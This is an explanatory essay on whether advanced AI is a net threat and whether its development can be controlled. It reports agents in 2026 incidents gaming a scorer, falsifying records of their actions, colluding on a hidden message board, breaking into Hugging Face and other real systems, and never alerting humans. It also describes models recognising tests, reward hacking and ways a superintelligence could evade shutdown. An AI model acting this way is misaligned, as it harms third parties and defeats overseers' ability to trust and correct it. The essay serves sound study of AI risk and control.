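# Whether AI is a net threat to humanity or a safeguard, and whether all AI development can be controlled

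## What a net threat and full control mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise requires human thought. Its most capable products in the 2020s are large models that write text and program code and can carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether far more capable successors would endanger humanity or protect it. Some fear that people could no longer correct or switch off such machines, or that the machines would help design weapons. Others expect the same abilities to protect people against pandemics, war and other dangers that exist even without AI. There is also disagreement about whether humans could hold back all AI development worldwide if the danger proved too great.

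Whether AI is a net threat depends in part on whether its development can be controlled. If governments can decide who builds the most capable systems, and how fast, the risk that matters comes from the projects they allow. If they cannot, every developer with enough money and hardware sets its own standard of care, and everyone's safety depends on the least careful of them. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) argues similarly that a catastrophically dangerous system built in any one country would threaten all the others.

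### Compared with what

Net risk is the total chance of catastrophe with advanced AI minus the total chance without it, or with it later. AI is a net threat if the result is positive and a safeguard if it is negative. Both totals include background risk, which is catastrophic risk from sources other than AI, such as pandemics and nuclear war, because AI might raise or lower that risk too. Two people who agree about every danger can still disagree about the result if one compares advanced AI with never having it and the other compares it with having it later.

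Whether AI is a net threat depends on the alternative, which may be a world that never builds advanced AI. That comparison tests whether the technology is worth having at all, though only a permanent, worldwide ban would bring such a world about. Advocates of a pause usually have in mind the same technology some decades later, in the hands of people who understand it better. A regulator who cannot change the date can still compare two worlds that both have AI, one that developed it carefully and one that developed it carelessly.

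Whether AI counts as a net threat depends on the alternative it is compared with, as some invented figures show. Suppose dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, building advanced AI today carries a one-off 8% chance, and a safely built AI would permanently remove the other dangers. Suppose also that twenty more years of safety research would cut the 8% to 3%. Over a century without AI, the yearly risk compounds to 9.5%, so building AI now lowers the total risk by 1.5 percentage points, and AI is a safeguard. Waiting twenty years adds about 2% in background risk to the 3%, for a total of 4.9%. Compared with waiting, building now raises the risk by 3.1 points, so AI built now is a threat. If the first developer is careless and its attempt carries a 15% risk, building now is riskier even than never building. Over fifty years instead of a hundred, the risk without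 AI is only 4.9%, so building now is riskier than never building even at 8%.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers the rule that delaying AI tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined, and tends to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low. This is a reasonable first guess, but it leaves out how much the delay reduces the risk from AI. If twenty years of research left the 8% in the example unchanged, waiting would raise the total to 9.8%, even though AI would still be a far bigger danger than anything else in those twenty years. Delay might even increase the risk from AI, since the paper lists war and a "hardware overhang" (a stock of chips that builds up and that a developer could use all at once) among the factors that could do so.

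### Catastrophes, states and steps

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This is close to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) adopts. Economists sometimes use a narrower definition. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) includes only catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently reduce global welfare to about zero. Ord's definition arguably covers a future in which humanity lives in comfort but has permanently lost its say over what happens, while the economists' definition does not.

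Ord also thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. In most writing about AI, that event is a takeover by a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans. Kasirzadeh describes a slower route, in which smaller harms from AI weaken political institutions, markets and public trust over many years, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. If this route is real, an estimate that includes only a sudden takeover understates the risk. The additional risk is also hard to estimate, because AI would be one of several causes of the collapse.

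Risks also differ in how they grow with time. A state risk accrues for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. A step risk, sometimes called a transition risk, comes once, from going through a change such as building a more capable AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*, according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the entry's example of a state risk, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if there is no means of deflecting it, so there is a reason to end the exposure early. The size of a step risk does not generally depend on how long the step takes, and there is no default reason to hurry or delay. In the invented example, the 0.1% a year is a state risk and the 8% is a step risk.

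The entry associates state risks with nature and step risks with human invention, and gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. These associations don't always hold, since nuclear weapons are a human invention but the risk of nuclear war accumulates every year that the arsenals are ready for use. AI may not be purely a step risk either. If powerful models stay within reach of terrorists, or weaken institutions in the way Kasirzadeh describes, then AI also poses a state risk that continues after a safe first step.

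*Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, recounts that he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable, in large part because he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI. It also notes that concern for people now alive favours speed, because many of them could die in the next century of causes that advanced technology might prevent. Net risk doesn't count those ordinary deaths, so someone who gives them great weight could accept a positive net risk and still want AI soon.

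### How developers build and run a model

Whether AI development can be controlled depends on a few facts about how models are built and run. A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a fairly short program uses to turn an input into an output. Developers find good values for the weights through training, in which the model makes predictions about a vast body of data and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the next predictions. Running the finished model is called inference, whether the model is answering a user or working for hours as an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself). Training and inference both use compute, which can mean either the processing itself, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), or the chips that do it. Most of those chips are GPUs, processors that manufacturers first designed for graphics.

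Training a model takes far more hardware at any one time than running it. Barnett notes that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards. The weights of the leading open-weight models, which anyone may download, come to about one terabyte, roughly what a portable hard drive holds, so anyone with the weights and a modest cluster can run the model. A developer also can't easily undo the training of a dangerous model, because nobody yet knows how to prove to a distrustful rival that every copy is gone.

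Most proposals for holding AI back target training because it is large and relatively easy to notice. But the distinction between training and inference is less sharp than it was. Current "reasoning" models do better when they run for longer, so a developer can gain some extra capability by using more inference compute after training ends.

### Three levels of control

Ordinary regulation applies to companies that a government already knows about. It can require them to test their models, report incidents, admit auditors and pay for the harm they cause. Even this regulation was incomplete in late 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes requirements for independent audits slowly developing through US state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress, while outside evaluators still depended on the companies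 for access. That autumn, four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

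A capacity for restraint is more demanding. Under Barnett's definition, major governments would "retain the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions" if they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. Barnett mainly has in mind an agreement between states to limit training compute, but the restrictions could slow, steer or halt development, since all three need much the same means of monitoring. The restrictions would have to be quite broad, because Barnett counts as catastrophically dangerous any model that could cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help to build one that could, as well as any model that somebody could modify to do either.

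Being able to control AI development is different from wanting to. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Their disagreement was over whether to slow down, so it doesn't show whether governments could enforce a slowdown if they wanted one.

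Full control is the ability to see and stop dangerous AI development by anyone, anywhere, including criminal groups and gifted hobbyists. Bostrom has considered what this would require for a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* critically quotes a passage in which he calls it unacceptable for even one state to lack the machinery for "continuous surveillance and control of its citizens". Few governments could build such machinery, and many people would consider it a catastrophe in itself.

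Governments could still restrain AI development even if full control is out of reach. Full control fails as soon as one dangerous project escapes notice, but restraint can survive a good deal of evasion as long as the evaders lack the chips and skill to build anything catastrophic. Barnett thinks that governments might manage a few uncooperative states through diplomatic or economic pressure or the threat of force, but that a large enough stock of untracked hardware could defeat these efforts. How much restraint differs from full control therefore depends on how many chips it takes to train a dangerous model. While it takes tens of thousands, governments can ignore hobbyists. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough, a possibility Barnett raises, restraint through hardware would require watching everybody, and the argument against full control would apply to it too.

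### What AI systems could do by late 2026

By early December 2026 the newest frontier models included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, all of which appear in TheZvi's newsletter *AI #197*. The most striking recent result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two organisations that work with Lean certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Progress in AI research itself was quick but less complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks the company's agents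 finished unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. METR estimated that benchmark scores at Anthropic had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure, Mother Jones reported.

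These gains are largest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's best-known measure is also disputed. This is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) shows that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that forecasts based on the time horizon overstate, by a large and widening margin, the length of real research tasks that models can handle.

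## How AI systems could escape human control

Most fears of an AI takeover rest on an argument about loss of control, a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human interests. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) gives a short version. In this version, people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The systems will be highly competent, so they will gain the power to achieve their goals. They will then direct most of the future, to humanity's long-run loss. Longer versions add that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and resist correction, so even a system with a fairly harmless goal could come into conflict with people.

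The argument needs all its claims to be true, so small disagreements about each claim can lead to a large disagreement about the conclusion. Suppose a reader gives an 80% chance to each of four claims, assuming the earlier ones hold: that AI systems will pursue goals, that training will give them the wrong goals, that these goals will lead them to seek power, and that people will fail to stop them. The conclusion then has a probability of about 41%. If the reader gives each claim a 50% chance instead, the probability falls to about 6%.

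The multiplication covers only this one route. Grace and Young also describe people losing control by handing more and more decisions to systems that decide better than they do, which could happen even if no system ever sought power. They counter that owning far superior software doesn't generally seem to disempower people, even when it makes many decisions for them.

### What AI systems pursue

A chess program has a goal in the sense meant here, because it picks moves that lead to a win and picks different ones when its opponent blocks them. Having such a goal doesn't require conscious experience, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls it a common misconception that a dangerous AI would have to be conscious. Companies have commercial reasons to build systems that pursue goals, since customers would rather hand over a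 whole task than supervise each step. The AI agents on sale in 2026 already pursued goals in this sense.

An AI agent usually stops when its task is over. A takeover seems to require a goal that a system pursues across many tasks, perhaps for years, and a model could be very capable without having one. This is probably the best reason to doubt that useful AI systems will be dangerous. It gets weaker as customers ask for longer projects, because an agent that runs a business for five years has something close to a lasting goal. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* offers another objection, that people already coordinate with others whose goals are very different and sometimes bad. However, people usually do this with others who are not vastly more powerful than themselves.

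Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can arise because developers don't write goals into a model directly. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, so a model can learn to score well without doing what they intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly for points and never finished the course.

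Even if a score rewards the right behaviour, developers can't tell from it why a model behaves that way. A model that pursues the user's interests and one that pursues approval may act identically throughout training, then differently once the action that wins approval is no longer the one that serves the user. Rendall and colleagues note that many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so developers may find out which goal a model has only after deploying it.

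An AI system with a flawed goal may not cause a catastrophe. One counterargument Grace and Young list is that it is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for humans. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and in ordinary use they mostly do roughly what people ask. Developers can also correct the faults they notice. But this is less reassuring the more power a system has, since a fault that only annoys the user of an office assistant could be disastrous in a system that runs an army.

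Some writers hope that a superintelligence would discover the right values by reasoning. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings converge on moral truths, and that a system could recognise such truths without acting on them.

### Why a system might seek power

Many writers have concluded that capable AI systems will tend to seek power, whether or not anyone intends them to, because power is useful for almost any goal. A system that plans to cure a disease will get further with more money, more computers and nobody to switch it off, and so will one that plans to corner the market in paper clips.

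In a simple case, an AI system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a 75% chance that one of those three ranks highest, so that the system does better by staying on. With 99 outcomes available to a system that stays on, the chance rises to 99%. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves more generally that in environments with certain symmetries, most possible reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

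The weak point of the theorems is their assumption that goals are random. Developers select for particular behaviour, including stopping when a user says so, and a system that values obedience would rank being switched off highly whenever its operators wanted that. The theorems also describe perfect decision-makers, and trained models are not perfect. They are informative if training leaves a system's goals largely to chance, but nobody knows how far it does.

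Rendall and colleagues describe another source of power-seeking that doesn't depend on training errors. States want AI that serves their own interests, so the most powerful systems may well come from governments trying to expand their influence, and those that neglect power will lose ground to rivals. They report that Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on misaligned power-seeking in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that it poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

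### Whether people could stop it

Rendall and colleagues think that trying to unplug a dangerous superintelligence would fail, because it would have a strong incentive to prevent this. It could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or steal sensitive information to bargain with. If it could also hide its aims until it was strong enough, people might get no warning. Rendall and colleagues compare humans trying to control such a system to small children trying to control an adult.

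Comparisons like this one assume that intelligence decides such contests. Grace and Young give some reasons to doubt this. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Humans may owe their position less to individual brains than to the tools and knowledge that culture passes on. Powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually regained independence. An AI system also needs electricity, chips and repairs. As long as people supply these, a system that destroyed humanity would soon destroy itself. This dependence may be temporary, because advanced robots would end it.

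People would also have AI systems on their side. Grace and Young suggest that users could track which systems are trustworthy and make them compete for business, much as they do with companies that are more competent than any individual. This only works if the systems don't join forces against their users. An incident in July 2026 was an unusually direct, though limited, test of whether they would.

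### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face incident began when AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart started leaving messages for each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, during a training run. A team at the company saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't learn how significant it was. On 8 July, agents taking a cybersecurity test set up a new message board after the company had unknowingly wiped the old one. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring didn't raise an alarm until 19 July, by which time agents had also attacked OpenAI's internal networks.

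Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

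The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Many agents concluded that their own task was impossible and looked for a way to trick the automated scorer. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It attributed about 60% of the decisions mainly to curiosity about how the scorer worked, and about 30% to a search for solutions or records of other attempts. An engineer at Hugging Face reached a similar view, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' effort was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to defeat.

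This is good evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced them. The agents' behaviour also resembled the predicted drive for power. Some stopped working on their own tasks to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group, and 66 of the 100 agents were classified as having a broader interest in such resources. But the evidence goes against a drive for self-preservation, since some agents deliberately risked or ended their own runs to get information that would help the others cheat.

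The agents' relations with one another are perhaps more worrying. Wijk and colleagues found that many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Of 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, more than 90% quickly joined in and a few refused. The investigators' search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried. This gives little reason to hope that AI systems will report one another, although OpenAI had not trained these agents to do so.

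However, the investigators saw little sign that the agents were conspiring against people. The agents worked hard to falsify records of their own actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, they did so to fool the scorer, and they only rarely reasoned about deceiving humans. This finding is less certain than the head count. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

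OpenAI had run the test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff over a day before the breach. Both findings are OpenAI's own, but they suggest that ordinary precautions can greatly reduce the danger from present models if developers use them everywhere. One of the investigators was more pessimistic, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this might be the last major warning shot.

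OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected to the internet. The models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

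The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real system, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its malicious software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and the software ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but it had already broken in.

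Anthropic saw no evidence that any model pursued a goal of its own, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the models that mistook the real world for a simulation. It is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, because a system that keeps attacking on the assumption that the challenge must permit it is dangerous whether or not it has goals of its own. Anthropic drew only a cautious conclusion from the newest model's better behaviour, since the three cases were not a controlled comparison.

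The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident while the American companies were still investigating theirs. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with several models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), dates the activity to 25–28 July and says the attempts were unsuccessful and caused no known real-world harm. AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that Mythos 5 took most of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took some, and that the institute asked people to interpret the results "with caution and nuance". One reason for caution is that AISI had deliberately given the models internet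 access and turned off some of their safety filters, according to Cyber Daily.

In all these cases people stopped the agents once they noticed them, and the investigators found no hostility towards humans. Agents took harmful actions that nobody had asked for, and some continued for days, but no developer permanently lost control of its models. The delay at OpenAI is the most troubling part, because more than a week passed between the first intrusion at Hugging Face and OpenAI's alarm. OpenAI wrote that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", and it paused some of its training.

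Developers' risk ratings measure what harm a model could do, whether or not it has any tendency to do it unasked. With each major release, OpenAI publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and risks, and rates the model's capacity for serious harm in areas such as cybersecurity. In August 2026 the company warned that its Astra models might have "cyber-critical capabilities", and in September it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The model behind most of the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so agents didn't need Astra's abilities to break into another company.

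A good result on a test of what a model tends to do could mean that the model is safe, or only that it recognised the test. Rendall and colleagues cite the GPT-6 Astra system card as evidence that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested, and other research suggests that they sometimes change their behaviour when they do.

### Proofs that control is impossible

Some computer scientists believe that no amount of testing could be enough, because controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The most precise argument starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and every input.

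*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, uses the halting problem to show that no program can always predict harm. Suppose a program Harm(R, D) could always correctly determine whether program R would harm humans when run on data D. For any program T and input I, one could write a new program that first runs T on I, in a way that can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program would harm humans if and only if T stops on I, so applying Harm to it would reveal whether T stops. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so a perfect harm checker can't exist. Because a superintelligence could in principle run any program, the paper concludes that nobody could contain one with certainty by calculating in advance whether its actions would cause harm.

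The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that has to be right about all possible programs. It may still be possible to find out the truth about a particular one. Even a beginner can see that a program that only prints one word will stop, despite Turing's theorem on the halting problem. Engineers can also choose to build systems that are easier to check. For example, a program with a built-in limit of a billion steps is certain to stop. A cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove safe, though it would then reject many harmless ones.

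Fred Cohen proved a similar result in the 1980s, showing that no program can recognise every possible computer virus without error, yet antivirus software is still useful. The construction that Alfonseca and colleagues use does not depend on intelligence. It applies equally to an ordinary laptop, which can also run any program given enough memory.

None of this shows that a modern AI model is controllable. A formal proof that such a model is safe is far beyond present methods, because the model is enormous, it acts in a world that nobody can describe in full, and "harm" has no agreed mathematical definition. But control doesn't always require prediction, since a person can switch off a machine without knowing what it would have done next, as long as the switch is out of the machine's reach. Whether a superintelligence could reach the switch depends on power and engineering, not on the halting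 problem.

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control over AI and argues that none gives people both safety and control. His example is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. An aligned car infers that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym for the sake of their health. In his view, explicit control is dangerous, and each step away from it moves decisions from the passenger to the machine.

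The trade-off is real, but many people would be content with a car that stops at the first safe place and lets them override it. Yampolskiy also offers a paradox. If someone orders a fully obedient AI to disobey, it can't comply, since obeying the order means disobeying it. This only rules out obedience to every conceivable order, which nobody needs. He is more persuasive when he points out that no one has shown the control problem to be solvable, and argues that those who want to build a superintelligence should have to show this first. The lack of such a proof is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

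### Doubts about superintelligence

All of this matters less if nobody is going to build a superintelligence. The usual account of how one could arrive quickly is that AI systems would improve AI systems, which would then improve the next ones faster. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against this account in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025). Rendall and colleagues, who take a rapid rise seriously, say his paper might be among the strongest pieces against it.

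The dispute is largely about whether improvements in AI bring increasing or diminishing returns. In a simple model, the ability of AI systems, A, grows at a rate proportional to A<sup>k</sup>. If k is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and growth runs away. If k is 1, doublings come at a steady pace, and if it is less than 1, they take longer and longer. Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that growth would keep accelerating for long. Good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Economists have estimated, for instance, that sustaining the steady doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. A single slow step, such as building a chip factory, can also hold up an otherwise fast process. And in areas such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains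 in performance.

These are strong reasons not to take an explosion for granted. They are weaker reasons to doubt that AI will surpass humans at all, since slower progress could eventually reach the same level. The faster growth in benchmark scores that METR found at Anthropic in 2026 suggests that returns have been good so far, though a year of data can't show how long that will last. If Thorstad is right, the main benefit is that people would have more time to see and learn from failures like those of July 2026 before AI systems became too powerful to stop.

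The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the idea of superintelligence is clear enough to reason about. Rendall and colleagues quote him asking how anyone can constructively define something that, by hypothesis, people can't currently conceive of. They answer that being hard to conceive of doesn't make a threat improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. Their answer is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, but Fearon's question is still a reason to doubt detailed predictions of what a superintelligence would do.

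Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a more technical objection. He thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence by growing larger, because they lack a proper model of the physical world and can't plan well. In talks since 2023 he has also argued that their errors compound because they produce text one small piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n pieces stays on course with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. If e is 0.1%, that probability is about 37% for a thousand pieces and less than 0.01% for ten thousand.

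The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. Agents in 2026 often could recover, because they ran their code and tried again when it failed. A computer-checked proof 17 million lines long would be hard to explain if models couldn't recover from errors. LeCun's doubts about the physical world are harder to dismiss, because so many recent successes are in mathematics and software.

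LeCun expects machines to match humans, but with a different design, in which a system uses an internal model of the world to plan how to satisfy objectives and safety limits that its designers have built in. Such a system could be easier to control than one that acquires its goals through training, but its designers would still have to specify the right objectives and limits, and a capable system might satisfy them in ways nobody wanted.

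## How AI could worsen weapons, war and institutional decline

An AI system with no harmful goals of its own could still help cause a catastrophe. A terrorist could ask an obedient system for help with a weapon. AI could lead governments into a war they would otherwise have avoided, by leaving them less time to think or making them afraid of falling behind. Over decades, companies and states could come to rely on machines instead of people, and would then have less reason to look after people. Better alignment would not remove these dangers, and it could make AI more useful to a terrorist.

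### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

Biological weapons are a common worry because a contagious disease can kill far more people than its makers could reach directly. Making such a weapon takes both knowledge and practical skill. AI models already outperform experts on some written biology tests, including tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. It is less clear whether an untrained person could turn a model's advice into a working experiment.

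*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with laboratory biology. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. About half, chosen at random, had the internet and the best LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The others had only the internet. Nobody taught either group laboratory techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

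Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

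Some of the other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues devised a pooled analysis and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

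The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, and its designers warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. Many participants made little use of what they had, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But participants had an easier time than a terrorist would in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to buy materials and could practise the tasks separately.

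People with some training might gain more from AI than beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest experts can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions, whereas the novices often couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. Governments are probably the most capable weapon-makers. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) warn that rivalry over AI could push some states to develop biological weapons. They repeat Ord's observation that the treaty banning such weapons has an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

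There is less evidence about chemical weapons. Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 study in which the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals examined whether AI could help create compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. She takes the study as a sign that AI lowers the technical barriers. But designing a toxic molecule is only one part of making a weapon, and the novices' trouble in the lab suggests that the practical part is harder to learn from a chatbot.

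The number of people who try to build a weapon may matter more than how much AI helps each of them. If a weapon that once seemed out of reach starts to look feasible, many more groups might attempt it, and the risk could rise severalfold even if AI barely improved each group's chances. A laboratory trial can't measure how many more would try, because it recruits and pays its participants.

Cyberattacks don't require a laboratory, so an AI agent can carry out every step itself. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, agents broke into a real company without being asked to, and a criminal could instruct a similar model to do the same. Commercial developers can refuse such requests and watch for suspicious use, but they cannot supervise anyone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware.

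AI can also help defenders, mainly by spotting intrusions faster. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that experts dispute whether attackers or defenders gain more, but they see a persuasive case that attackers do. One reason is that attackers can target the defender's AI. In one study they describe, corrupting 8% of the training data for a model that recommended drug doses changed the doses of half the patients by more than 75%. Few cyberattacks could threaten humanity directly. The greater danger is probably an attack on something other systems depend on, such as a power grid or the command of nuclear weapons.

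### AI and nuclear war

A nuclear-armed state deters attack if it could still destroy the attacker after suffering a surprise strike. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI could undermine this deterrence in several ways, some of which could occur long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

AI could give leaders less time to make decisions in a crisis. As armies automate, events may move faster than people can follow, and a government might let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have recently promised to keep humans in charge of these weapons. But the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision, and a weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might want a similar system. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI that assumed a perfectly rational opponent might have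 made mistakes during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy might also be able to trick such an AI.

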